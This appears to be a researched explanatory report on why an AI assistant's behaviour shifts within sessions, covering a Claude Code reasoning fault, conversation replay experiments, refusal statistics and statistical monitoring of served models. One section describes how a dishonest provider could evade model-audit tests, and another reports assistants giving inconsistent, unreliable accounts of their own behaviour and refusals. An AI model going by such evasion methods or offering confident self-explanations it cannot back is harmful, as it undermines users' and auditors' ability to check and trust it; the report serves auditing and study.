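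Suppose a programmer asks Claude to tidy up a project. Claude leaves one file's name unchanged because it works out that another program depends on it. The programmer then takes a 70-minute lunch break. Afterward, Claude can still read the conversation, but it no longer has its reason for keeping the name. An hour later it renames the file, and the other program stops working. The conversation looks complete on the screen, so the programmer may conclude that Claude has become careless.

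Because the service kept removing text from the history, the history no longer matched the cached copy, and the service had to process much of it again at every turn. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their limits faster than expected. The same bug probably caused both this complaint and the complaint that the model had become less intelligent.

### Why the decline looked general

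Outsiders would have found it hard to reconstruct the dates in the table. Between 4 March and 20 April, at least one of the changes was in effect on all but five days, and from 26 March to 7 April two were in effect at once. A programmer who had chosen high effort and never took long breaks would have noticed nothing until the third change on 16 April. One who used the default settings and took long breaks could have had a bad month, a few good days and then another bad spell.

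Each fix also helped only some of the people complaining. After Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, users with the reasoning fault still had a forgetful assistant for three more days. They could easily have concluded that the company had fixed nothing or was looking at the wrong problem.

Anthropic's own tests missed the reasoning fault for several reasons. It appeared only in sessions idle for more than an hour, and few tests include a pause that long. Many employees used a different version of Claude Code from the public one. Two unrelated experiments made the fault harder to reproduce, and one of them, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, hid it in most command-line sessions. The faulty code also passed several human and automated reviews. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

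The company later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code for context, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic credits users with making the fixes possible, particularly those who reported problems through the program or posted specific, reproducible examples. It said that more of its employees would use the public version from then on, and that it would test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model separately.

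### Traces that point away from a safeguard

Usage limits, server load and software faults usually affect harmless subjects as much as sensitive ones. They differ from one another in whom they affect and when they start and stop.

| Cause | Who notices it | When it starts and stops | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage limit | One account, in all its chats | From the end of the allowance until the reset | Usage meter, reset time, sometimes a new model name |
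| Busy server | Many accounts at once | Rises and falls with demand | Slow replies or capacity errors |
| Changing batch size | Potentially anyone | Can affect any request | Different wording, with no notice |
| Software fault | People with the same product, version or type of server | Often from one software release to another | Similar complaints from unrelated users |
| Safeguard triggered by content | People whose chats contain flagged material | After the flagged text | Sometimes a notice or a refusal category |

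A usage limit is the easiest of these causes to confirm. Claude's settings show current usage and the time left, and when a user starts paying for extra usage, the message "Now using credits" appears. That message can arrive late. According to Anthropic, the warning about an approaching limit may still be on screen when paid usage begins, which can make users think Claude has cut them off. A separate error, unrelated to the usage limit or safety, appears when a message is too long for the chat.

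Slow replies are weaker evidence, because safety checks can cause them too. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured open models that several companies offer, and found that the same model's speed varied with the provider and the time. A user who changes provider and gets quicker replies has therefore learned little about why the first one was slow.

Comparing products can help identify faults. In spring 2026, a programmer who sent the same work to Claude through the API, with the same settings and the full history, would have avoided all three changes. If the results differed from those in Claude Code, that would have suggested that the cause was in Claude Code rather than the model. The cause might not have been a fault, though, since an app can also have safeguards that the API lacks.

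The reasoning fault is the hardest of these cases to tell from adaptive moderation. It began partway through a session, lasted until the end and disappeared in a new one, much like a safeguard that stays active after a flag. The best clue was that Claude became forgetful after long breaks, whatever the subject. A user who noticed this had good evidence against a safeguard, but few people would think to record their breaks.

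## Replaying a conversation to find the cause of a change

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so anyone with the text of a conversation can replay it by sending it again, with or without edits, to see whether the same change recurs. If an edit reliably makes the change disappear, the edited text contributed to it. If the change never recurs in unedited replays, the cause may lie outside the text, such as a busy server or a restricted account.

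Suppose a colleague who can program helps the museum volunteer investigate her three-line caption. Replaying works well for harmless conversations like hers, but repeating a request that a safeguard has flagged can count as further risky activity, as it can under OpenAI's account-wide checks, and so change the behavior being tested.

### From the saved transcript to a full replay

The first step is to save the transcript, the time of each turn, any notices, and the model's name wherever the app or a log shows it, since a new name means the model was switched. This record usually lacks reminders inserted into the conversation, and it may include old messages that the model no longer receives.

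A transcript alone is rarely enough to identify what caused a change. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes an 86-turn session in which a model readily assessed outside companies but kept declining to assess its own provider. Lee makes no claim about the cause and leaves replication to later work. The refusals could have resulted from the subject, the earlier turns or the wording of the questions.

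The next step is to repeat the last question, to test whether the odd reply was due to chance. The volunteer should regenerate the reply or return to her earlier message, because asking again below the odd reply would make it part of the history. In Larsen's refusal tests, a single reply from one Llama model at temperature 1 matched the model's usual decision about 90% of the time, and three replies raised this only to about 95%. Ten replies are more sensible for an app that doesn't show its temperature, though all ten would still be cautious 5% of the time if the true rate of cautious replies were 74%. Besides chance, little differs between repeats except the time and the remaining usage allowance.

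Asking in a fresh chat tests whether the history matters. If the warning appears there too, the accumulated conversation was not needed to produce it, and the model's fixed training or the app's standing instructions are more likely causes. But a fresh chat removes the length, the earlier answers, any reminders and the volunteer's explanation that she is writing for a museum, all at once. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) reran real chats with four models and found that replies got substantially worse when the models saw only the latest message, although 36.4% of messages made sense alone. The volunteer should therefore restate her purpose in the new chat. Saved memories and safety summaries may also carry over.

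In a full replay, the colleague can send all 59 recorded exchanges through the API, followed by the question, and have the model write only the reply at turn 60. If the caution returns, the visible text is enough to cause it, whether through drift, the model's training or a classifier that also covers the API. If it doesn't return, the cause may be something the replay left out, such as the app's system prompt, a reminder, compaction or a fault in the app.

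A full replay can also introduce differences, because the model may run at a different effort level and without its earlier reasoning. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that models sometimes detect that earlier answers are not their own, and that reloading a transcript can add hidden formatting that changes the results.

Developers use the same technique on a large scale. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how a developer can take the openings of recent conversations and have an unreleased model write the next reply, to estimate how often it will misbehave. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way, after removing identifying details. Because the new model writes only one reply per conversation, the method can miss how users would adapt to it. OpenAI has also tried the technique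 on WildChat, a public collection of chats whose users agreed to their release.

### Replacing the assistant's earlier answers

If the full replay reproduces the change, the colleague can test whether the assistant's earlier answers help sustain it by replacing them with neutral text and leaving the volunteer's messages unchanged. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a program that grouped data by one method and later asked for a different method. The model kept a setting that suited only the first method, which caused a bug. Without the previous answer in its context, it wrote correct code.

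Removing answers also removes any useful information in them and can change the style of the next reply. When Huang and colleagues replaced old answers with one-sentence summaries, the models' replies became about a quarter shorter. A tester who measures caution by reply length could mistake the shortening for an effect of the safeguard.

Li and colleagues used replay to study why models do worse when a task arrives in pieces. They took finished conversations, replaced every assistant answer except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

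That small average combines large gains and large losses. On tasks graded pass or fail, the edited replay turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software functions. They fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, probably because later requests built on code that the edit had removed.

"Acknowledged" is also much shorter than a normal answer, so the improvement could have come from the shorter history. To test this, Li and colleagues repeated the word until each replacement had as many words as the original. On a subset of 264 conversations, the short replacement raised scores by 0.069 and the length-matched one by 0.068. The content of the old answers therefore seems to have mattered more than their length. However, the match was imperfect because it counted words instead of tokens, and the true difference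 between the two gains could still be almost 0.04 in either direction.

### The unedited replay

Li and colleagues then looked for individual answers that had harmed the result. They chose 237 failures, conversations that scored clearly worse than the same task given all at once, and neutralised one answer at a time. After each edit, the model rewrote all its later answers to the same recorded user messages. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one edit improved the result. Most single edits changed nothing, and about 11% made the result worse. The distance between the edited answer and the final request made almost no difference, so a user cannot find the harmful turn just by checking the latest ones.

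Some of that 63.7% is luck, because each conversation had about six edits and therefore six new chances to succeed. Suppose that simply rerunning a failed conversation works 10% of the time. The chance of at least one success in six reruns would be

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

without a single helpful edit.

An unedited replay controls for this. It starts from the same point in the conversation and leaves the old answer as it was, and the model rewrites the same later answers. Any improvement in that run comes from regeneration alone, so

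effect of the edit = score after edited replay − score after unedited replay

Li and colleagues ran this control on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B. Edited replays scored 0.085 higher on average than unedited ones. Of 219 edits, 57 did better than their matching unedited replays, 127 did the same and 35 did worse. Editing therefore had an effect beyond chance, at least for this model, but individual results were noisy. The team also took the strongest edit from each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more at temperature zero. Only 43 of the 60 gave the same kind of result all three times.

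These replays reuse the user's recorded messages unchanged. If the volunteer's colleague changes the answer at turn 30 to "Acknowledged", the volunteer's request at turn 31 to shorten its second sentence no longer makes sense. In a live conversation, she would have written something else.

A tester can edit the user's words too. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), researchers rewrote one user message and kept the rest of the conversation fixed. The rewrite changed the assistant's next response in the predicted direction in four models from three providers. The researchers used McNemar's test, which compares each original with its edited version and counts only the pairs in which the outcome changed.

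The colleague could do the same with 40 saved caption sessions by changing "black powder" to "iron wedges" in the last question. If 12 replies lose their warning and 2 gain one, the edit probably matters. If the edit had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The result would show that mentioning an explosive matters, but not whether a classifier or the model itself reacts to it.

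### Comparing times, accounts and products

The remaining comparisons test causes outside the transcript. Running the same replay at different hours tests for server load, although the evidence that time of day affects quality is weak. Time of day can also bias the other tests. If the colleague runs every long version in the morning and every short one in the afternoon, any difference between them could come from server load. Alternating the two versions avoids this.

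Paired requests from two accounts can reveal an account-wide check, and they also test for usage limits and safety summaries. The accounts may still differ in saved memories, personal settings and any experiments the company is running on some users, so it helps to turn off memory where possible.

Comparing the app with the API would have helped with the Claude Code faults, and it also tests for effects of the app's instructions and reminders. The app and the API may also differ in reasoning effort and tools, so the colleague should match these where possible. The volunteer can compare accounts and try a fresh chat herself, but she needs the API, or a colleague who can use it, to replay the conversation with edited answers.

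### A two-by-two test

Length and content usually change together in a real session, so a tester can vary each on its own to separate their effects. In an invented test, the colleague prepares histories of 5 or 55 turns, made up of captions about either wildflowers or accidents in quarry blasting. Every conversation ends with the same harmless question about black powder, and the colleague runs each of the four combinations 40 times.

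| | Neutral history | Sensitive history |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | 5% refused (2 of 40) | 15% refused (6 of 40) |
| **Long** | 10% refused (4 of 40) | 55% refused (22 of 40) |

Even in the short conversations, any earlier turn can affect the model's response. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a single harmless earlier exchange made all nine tested models less compliant.

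With neutral content, the longer history raises refusals by 5 points. With sensitive content, it raises them by 40. The difference between these two increases is the interaction:

(55 − 15) − (10 − 5) = 35 points

If length alone were responsible, as with the random padding that made GPT-4.1-nano refuse more, the two increases should have been similar. The 95% margin of error for this interaction is about 22 points either way, so the true value is probably between 13 and 57 points. With 10 runs per combination, the margin would be 44 points, and the same percentages could easily arise by chance. Forty runs of a single transcript would also be weak evidence about other transcripts, so the colleague should write several histories of each kind.

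The interaction shows that the effect of length depends on the content of the history, but several mechanisms could produce this dependence. A classifier that adds up mentions of explosives could produce it, as could a model trained to connect signals across a conversation, as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT. Both would be adaptive moderation. Drift could also produce it, as an artifact, if the model put a safety warning in one early blasting caption and then kept copying its own warnings until they turned into refusals.

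Replacing the assistant's earlier answers with neutral text of the same length helps test whether it refuses because it is copying habits from those answers. If refusals stay near 55%, copying is not necessary for the effect. If they fall, the result is ambiguous, because a classifier that reads the whole exchange would also have less to react to. A refusal category in the API's response would be much better evidence of a classifier. Only the developer can run the decisive test, which is to repeat the same conversations with the classifier switched off.

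### How far one sudden change should shift an opinion

The Bayes calculation for a rise in refusals also works for a single sudden change. Suppose that adaptive moderation acts in 5% of sessions like the volunteer's. A sudden change appears in 60% of the moderated sessions and in 10% of the others, where drift, faults or chance cause it. By Bayes' rule,

P(moderation | change) = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.03 / 0.125 = 24%

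In 1,000 sessions, 50 would be moderated, and 30 of those would show a sudden change. Of the other 950, 95 would also show one. A user who blamed a safeguard for every sudden change would be wrong in 95 of 125 cases.

After a sudden change, the probability that moderation acted depends heavily on how often it acts overall, which users rarely know. If it acts in 1% of sessions, the probability is about 6%, but if it acts in 20%, as it might for someone who works in computer security, the probability is 60%.

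Replays can add evidence to this. Suppose the change returns in a replay with the original history but not in one with neutral text of the same length, and that this happens in 80% of moderated sessions with a sudden change and 20% of unmoderated ones. The odds of moderation then rise fourfold, from 30 : 95 to 120 : 95, which is a probability of 56%, so moderation is now slightly more likely than not. These percentages are invented, but a real estimate would also need to account for how often the same result appears without a safeguard.

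### Asking the assistant why it changed

An assistant's own account of why its behavior changed is weak evidence, though asking for it is the easiest test. In August 2025, the social network X suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025) reports that Grok afterwards gave users several explanations for the suspension, including its statements about Gaza, technical bugs and the platform's policy on hateful conduct. Musk said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended".

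An assistant that explains its own caution is often in the same position. It can read the transcript and any reminders still in its input, but it normally has no access to an external classifier's score, the server load or the text that compaction removed.

Models have limited access to their own workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this by adding the activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a Claude model while it ran, then asking the model whether it noticed anything unusual. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

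In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's answer, and Claude described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also added the concept of bread to Claude's earlier activations, Claude accepted the word as intentional, although it had not chosen the word in either case.

Lindsey counts a model's report on an internal state as genuine only if it is accurate, depends on that state, and does not come from reading the model's own earlier output. An assistant may be right when it rereads the chat and suggests that the mention of explosives made it careful, but the volunteer could have made the same guess from the same text.

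Models do better at predicting whether they will refuse. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict their response to a request, then gave them the request in a fresh chat. Overall accuracy ranged from 80% to 96%, but fell to between 56% and 79% for requests that a model usually but not always refused or answered. Weapons were among the hardest subjects, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly predicted its response to a question on the composition of common explosives only half the time. The volunteer's question is close to that uncertain area. Gondil tested only fresh chats, so the results do not show whether a model can detect that a long conversation has changed it.

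Predicting a refusal does not explain what caused it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models what change to the input would have changed their answer, and found their suggestions either trivial or unreliable. A replay can test a change directly, by making it and running the conversation again.

Models also differ in whether and how they explain their refusals. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons for 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason for 92% of its own. An ethical explanation from Claude may therefore reflect its usual style more than the cause of a particular refusal.

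The wording of the question can also steer the answer. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four leading models an impossible task and had them rate their own strain from 1 to 7 at each step. One tool's description suggested it would relieve strain, but the tool did nothing to help with the task. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, though none of the 200 runs succeeded. A user who asks "Has a safety filter made you more careful?" similarly supplies an explanation for the model to adopt.

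Self-reports may become more useful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites studies in which training made self-reports more faithful. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that accurate self-descriptions emerged much later in training than the behaviour they described, so a model can acquire a habit well before it can describe it accurately. Better introspection would still not reveal a classifier that runs outside the model.

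A fluent explanation can mislead people. A user study in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) found that after-the-fact explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Explanations can also vary between identical runs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, so the volunteer can regenerate the explanation several times to see whether it stays the same. Agreement would not prove it right, because a model can repeat the same wrong explanation. The assistant's account is best used to suggest the next edit. If it attributes the change to the word "explosives", the colleague can remove the word and run the replay again.

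### Signs and rival explanations

| Sign | What it favours | Rival explanation | Useful next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An odd reply rarely returns when regenerated | Chance | A brief fault or a one-turn reminder | More repeats, some at another hour |
| The change appears in the old chat but not in a fresh one | Drift, lost context or adaptive moderation | The new question has a different context | Restate the original purpose in the fresh chat |
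| The change appears in the app but not in an API replay | The app's instructions, a reminder or a fault | Different settings or safeguards | Match the model and effort level |
| Neutral text of the same length causes the same change | Drift from length alone | A classifier that treats length as risk | Test unrelated harmless tasks at that length |
| The change disappears when neutral text replaces earlier answers | The model was building on its own words | A classifier was reacting to those answers, or the model got lucky | Length-matched and unedited replays |
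| Only a long, sensitive history raises refusals | Adaptive moderation | A trained habit without a separate filter, or drift driven by content | Look for a refusal category |
| One account sees the change on every subject | A usage limit or account-wide checks | Saved memory or a company experiment | Check the usage meter and send paired requests from another account |
| Many users see the change at the same time | A software fault or server load | A newly adjusted safeguard | Compare harmless subjects and check the status page |
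| The model's name changes | A fallback or a usage limit | A routing fault or a wrong label | Look for a notice and the reset time |
| The assistant forgets an early detail | Drift or compaction | Chance | Restate the detail and ask again |
| The assistant blames a safeguard | Very little by itself | A plausible guess prompted by the question | Edit the supposed trigger and replay |

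## Monitoring a served model with statistical tests

Replay tests only work if the same model answers every run. If a provider updates the model on Tuesday, a conversation replayed on Monday and again on Wednesday may turn out differently regardless of what the tester edited. An update can also arrive during a session, so a new version might write the reply at turn 60 with no visible sign of the change.

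Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that providers change system prompts, classifiers and serving software while a model's name stays the same. OpenAI's API has offered a code, system_fingerprint, that is meant to identify the configuration behind each reply. In spring 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes across six model names, using the same prompt and settings throughout. Even the steadiest, a GPT-4o snapshot from May 2024, returned 37 different codes, and the most common one appeared in only 19% of replies. The code is therefore little use for spotting a particular update, so outsiders test the model's behaviour instead.

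### Comparing answers from two dates

The basic method is a two-sample test. A tester sends the same prompts on two dates and checks whether the answers could come from one distribution. If P is the distribution of answers on the first date and Q the distribution on the second, the null hypothesis is

H₀: P( · | x) = Q( · | x) for every test prompt x

Suppose the tester asks a model to pick a letter from A to D, 50 times in March and 50 times in April. It picks A 30 times in March and 18 times in April. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester pools the 100 answers, shuffles them into two groups of 50 and records the difference in the number of As, repeating this thousands of times. If nothing changed, the dates are interchangeable, so the shuffles show how large a difference chance can produce. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real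 one. Here it is about 3%, below the usual 5% threshold, so the tester rejects H₀, the hypothesis that nothing changed.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use five multiple-choice prompts of this kind and 250 requests per check, which costs less than five cents for the models they priced. They designed the test for relays, companies that resell access to other developers' models and could save money by substituting a cheaper one. But for some models, even small changes to the instructions or settings caused a rejection although the model was the same. A rejection means that the answers changed, and the cause could be anywhere in the service.

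Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, list new weights, a revised safety policy, a different serving system and ordinary randomness as possible causes of a change in a served model's output. They advise companies to run their own fixed prompts before accepting an update. In their trial, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. They suspected a silent change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, too few to rule out chance.

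### False alarms from repeated tests

At a 5% threshold, one test in 20 raises a false alarm when nothing has changed. A daily test would raise about 18 a year. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one within 30 days would be

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

A user who searched a month of such results for an explanation of one odd chat would probably find an alarm.

The simplest remedy is to use a stricter threshold. Dividing the 5% threshold by 365 keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year of daily tests to at most 5%, but the tester then needs stronger evidence to detect a real change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off for continuous monitoring. The monitor updates a statistic Wₜ with each new result and raises an alarm the first time Wₜ exceeds a limit b. Raising b reduces false alarms but delays detection.

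*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) combines the results of repeated tests using e-values. An e-value is a score that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed, so a score of 20 or more can arise by chance at most 5% of the time. Methods based on e-values can preserve this kind of guarantee however often the tester checks the accumulated evidence. The team's monitor typically sends 800 short requests every few hours. In controlled trials, it detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and reduced numerical precision at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a small temperature change, from 0.7 to 0.6.

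In December 2025 the monitor flagged a change at Parasail, a company that hosts open models. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed, so the alarm was correct, although the cause was not a new model. At another host, DeepInfra, nearly every check in November 2025 raised an alarm. When a service fluctuates that much, an alarm is weak evidence about a chat that took place at the same time.

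### Log-probability tracking

A written answer shows only which tokens were sampled. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) showed that these allow a far cheaper test. The test sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output, and records the log-probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates.

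These numbers vary slightly even between identical requests, partly because of batching, so the test compares averages:

S = (1/m) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in the two samples, and m is the number of tokens. Suppose "Hello" averages −0.50 at first and −0.62 later, while "Hi" averages −1.20 and then −1.02. S is (0.12 + 0.18) / 2 = 0.15. Shuffling the samples shows whether 0.15 is more than the usual variation.

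The letter "x" works as a prompt because fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) usually adjusts all of the model's weights, which slightly shifts its answers even on unrelated subjects. The team tested this on 290 altered versions of five small open models:

| Test | AUROC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Scores on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
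| Wording of replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example, at about a thousandth of the cost of comparing replies. It was much worse at detecting LoRA, a common form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changed one model's weights hundreds to thousands of times less than full fine-tuning did. Anthropic named parameter-efficient fine-tuning as one possible method for its hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5.

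The team then checked 189 live endpoints (each is one provider's access point for one model) every hour for more than four months. They had no record of true changes to compare with, so they flagged a change only under a strict rule, when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This produced 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. No provider confirmed any of them, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

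None of the suspected changes involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints, even though Ristea and Mavroudis later found that OpenAI's configuration codes varied constantly. The two studies cover different periods, but together they suggest that many configuration changes barely affect a model's first token.

The main weakness of the method is access, because only 23% of the reachable endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter returned log-probabilities.

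### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes from output tokens alone. At temperature zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, even after a slight change to the model. But for some prompts, called border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, so rounding determines which one the model produces. A tiny change in the model can make it produce the same one every time. To find border inputs, the tester sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer.

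The basic test compares the set of tokens seen before, A, with the set seen later, B, and rejects H₀ if A ≠ B. Suppose a border input yields "yes" or "no" equally often. Three later samples will all match by chance

2 × (1/2)³ = 25%

of the time, which the test would wrongly count as a change. The chance that this happens with five independent border inputs at once is only about 0.1%. In practice the team uses five inputs, and averages how far the token frequencies have moved.

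On altered open models, this method reached an AUROC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method cost $67 and reached 0.88. The team also monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found eight changes that lasted at least four days. One matched the public changelog of the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. A customer who missed the changelog could have kept requesting the old name and received answers from the new model.

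The researchers found no border inputs on 22% of the 131 endpoints they searched. A service that hides the model's reasoning also hides its first token. Border inputs rarely carry over from one model to another, so a tester may need to find new ones each time the model changes.

### Ordinary questions and obscure facts

A provider could easily recognise a stream of requests containing only "x". Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use real questions from users instead and send each one once. The tester also runs a genuine copy of the model, which answers every question 100 times. Each answer gets a score for how unexpected its words are to the genuine model. The tester then finds where the API's answer ranks among the 100 local ones. If it scores higher than 37 of them, its rank r is 0.37. If the two models match, the ranks should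 spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test measures any unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [ (2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ ]²

where r₁ to rₙ are the ranks in ascending order.

The researchers simulated providers that sent anything from none to all of their requests to an altered model, and averaged the detection rate over that range. The average was 86% to 90% for hidden instructions that removed a model's safety limits, 39% to 64% for models compressed to 4 bits per weight, and 5% to 13% for models compressed to 8 bits. The test raises false alarms about 5% of the time, so the lowest results are no better than chance. Outsiders cannot use this test on Claude or the main ChatGPT models, because they have no genuine copy to run.

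Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, need access only to the official API. They look for facts so obscure that models tend to disagree, but that one model answers consistently, whether rightly or wrongly. For example, GPT-5.4 reliably gives 126 °C as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. The tester puts hundreds of such questions to a relay and counts the answers that differ from the official model's. If k of n answers differ, the p-value is

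P(X ≥ k), where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀)

and p₀ is a cautious upper estimate of how often the official model contradicts itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 contradicted itself on 1.3% of 224 questions, which gives a p₀ of about 4.4%. One relay's version differed on 13.4% of answers and failed the test, while another differed on 5.4% and passed.

The method caught all 155 substitutions in its main trial, with no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models. In the field, it flagged 7 of 28 relay endpoints. If a relay substitutes another model for only some requests, the share of substituted requests must reach 15% to 55%, depending on the models, for the test to detect the substitution 95% of the time.

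Fang and colleagues designed the test to ignore harmless differences in instructions and settings. Across 30 checks of genuine models under varied instructions, it raised no false alarms, while a test that compared the wording of replies raised 29. Ignoring these differences makes the test good at identifying a model, but it would probably also make it miss an inserted reminder.

### How a provider can evade a test

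*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest provider could recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, or could mix models. When 20% of the replies in a simulation came from a compressed model, a test that compared the wording of replies detected this only about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate. A provider can also withhold log-probabilities, which Anthropic's API did not offer in March 2025.

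Ordinary-looking questions make evasion harder, but Ristea and Mavroudis argue that no set of prompts can expose a provider that has tuned its service to pass them. Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted hardware, a sealed part of the processor that can certify which model it is running. In their trial with a small model and 64 simultaneous requests, using this hardware reduced output by less than 3%. But the provider has to install it and let customers check the certificates.

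A safeguard can pass these tests even if no one is trying to evade them. If the letter "x" never triggers a classifier, the reply to "x" is the same whether the classifier is on or off.

### What neutral prompts miss

Short, neutral prompts are good at detecting changes that affect everyone, but they miss safeguards that depend on a request's content, the conversation's history or the user's account. Even a random sample of real requests would often miss a rare safeguard. If a safeguard affects 0.03% of requests, as Anthropic estimated for the hidden one in Claude Fable 5, the chance that 1,000 random requests include at least one affected request is

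1 − (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

A 95% chance would take about 10,000 requests. The odds are worse if the cases are concentrated in a few accounts. If they all come from 0.1% of accounts, and the 1,000 requests come from ten accounts chosen at random, the chance that any of the ten is affected is only about 1%.

Including an affected request is also much easier than noticing it. A safeguard that alters 0.03% of replies can change the frequency of any given answer by at most 0.03 percentage points. For an answer that normally appears half the time, a standard sample-size formula gives

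n ≈ 7.8 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.0003² ≈ 43 million

replies on each date for an 80% chance of detecting the shift.

Tests work much better when their prompts cover the relevant subjects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracks how models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek respond to more than 400 social issues. It finds evidence that changes in refusals can reveal new company policies, even unannounced ones. This approach covers only the subjects that the testers choose.

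A tester could also check how the model behaves with a long history by replaying the same harmless conversation every week as the fixed prompt. At $3 per million input tokens, the price Chauvin and colleagues assumed for log-probability tracking, 100 requests with a 25,000-token history would cost $7.50, while 100 requests containing only "x" would cost less than a cent. The tester would also need to monitor the specific product in question. A monitor on Anthropic's API, for instance, would have missed the Claude Code faults of spring 2026.

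### What a steady baseline adds

A monitor that finds no change can still help to explain a single chat, because it makes a global update less likely. Suppose the museum volunteer gives a 10% chance that an update caused her odd caption. A monitor of the same model was running that afternoon. It detects 90% of updates large enough to alter a caption, and has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it raised no alarm,

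P(update | no alarm) = (0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 1.2%

The update is now an unlikely explanation, but the other explanations are only slightly more likely than before. If she had given adaptive moderation a 24% probability, that would rise to only about 26%, because the lack of an alert is just as compatible with drift, chance or a fault in the app.

An alarm from the monitor would have raised the probability of an update to 67%. That figure counts only updates large enough to matter, but the most sensitive tests also detect changes that no reader of a caption would notice. An alarm would be a more convincing explanation if responses to ordinary caption requests in fresh chats had changed on the same afternoon.

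## What developers should disclose

Replays and statistical tests are ways to try to recover facts that the developer usually has on file. The company that runs the museum volunteer's assistant can look up which model wrote her three-line caption, what text that model received, and whether a classifier flagged anything. How much of this the company should tell her depends partly on who else would learn it and what they could do with it.

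### Four levels of disclosure

Suppose that a safeguard did make the assistant more careful about black powder. The company could disclose that it has a safeguard for questions about explosives, that the safeguard acted on this reply, why it acted, or the exact rule, such as a classifier score above 0.7. These disclosures help different people:

| The developer discloses | Users | Researchers | Business customers | People seeking misuse |
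|---|---|---|---|---|
| That the safeguard exists | Know which subjects it may affect | Know what to test | Can choose a suitable model | Learn little they had not guessed |
| That it acted on this reply | Can check the answer or ask elsewhere | Can exclude affected runs | Can count failures and set up a substitute | Learn which requests to reword |
| Why it acted | Can correct a misunderstanding | Can study errors by subject | Can apply for verified access | Learn which check they have to get past |
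| The exact rule or threshold | Gain little | Can check the rule itself | Can predict blocks before launch | Can plan around the rule in advance |

Developers can announce that a safeguard exists with little downside, and they can be quite specific. Anthropic lists low-level programming for certain non-standard chips among the subjects its Fable models may hand to another model. But as the Fable 5 case showed, nobody can tell from an announcement whether the safeguard changed a particular reply, and the announcement may even lead the volunteer to suspect wrongly that it did.

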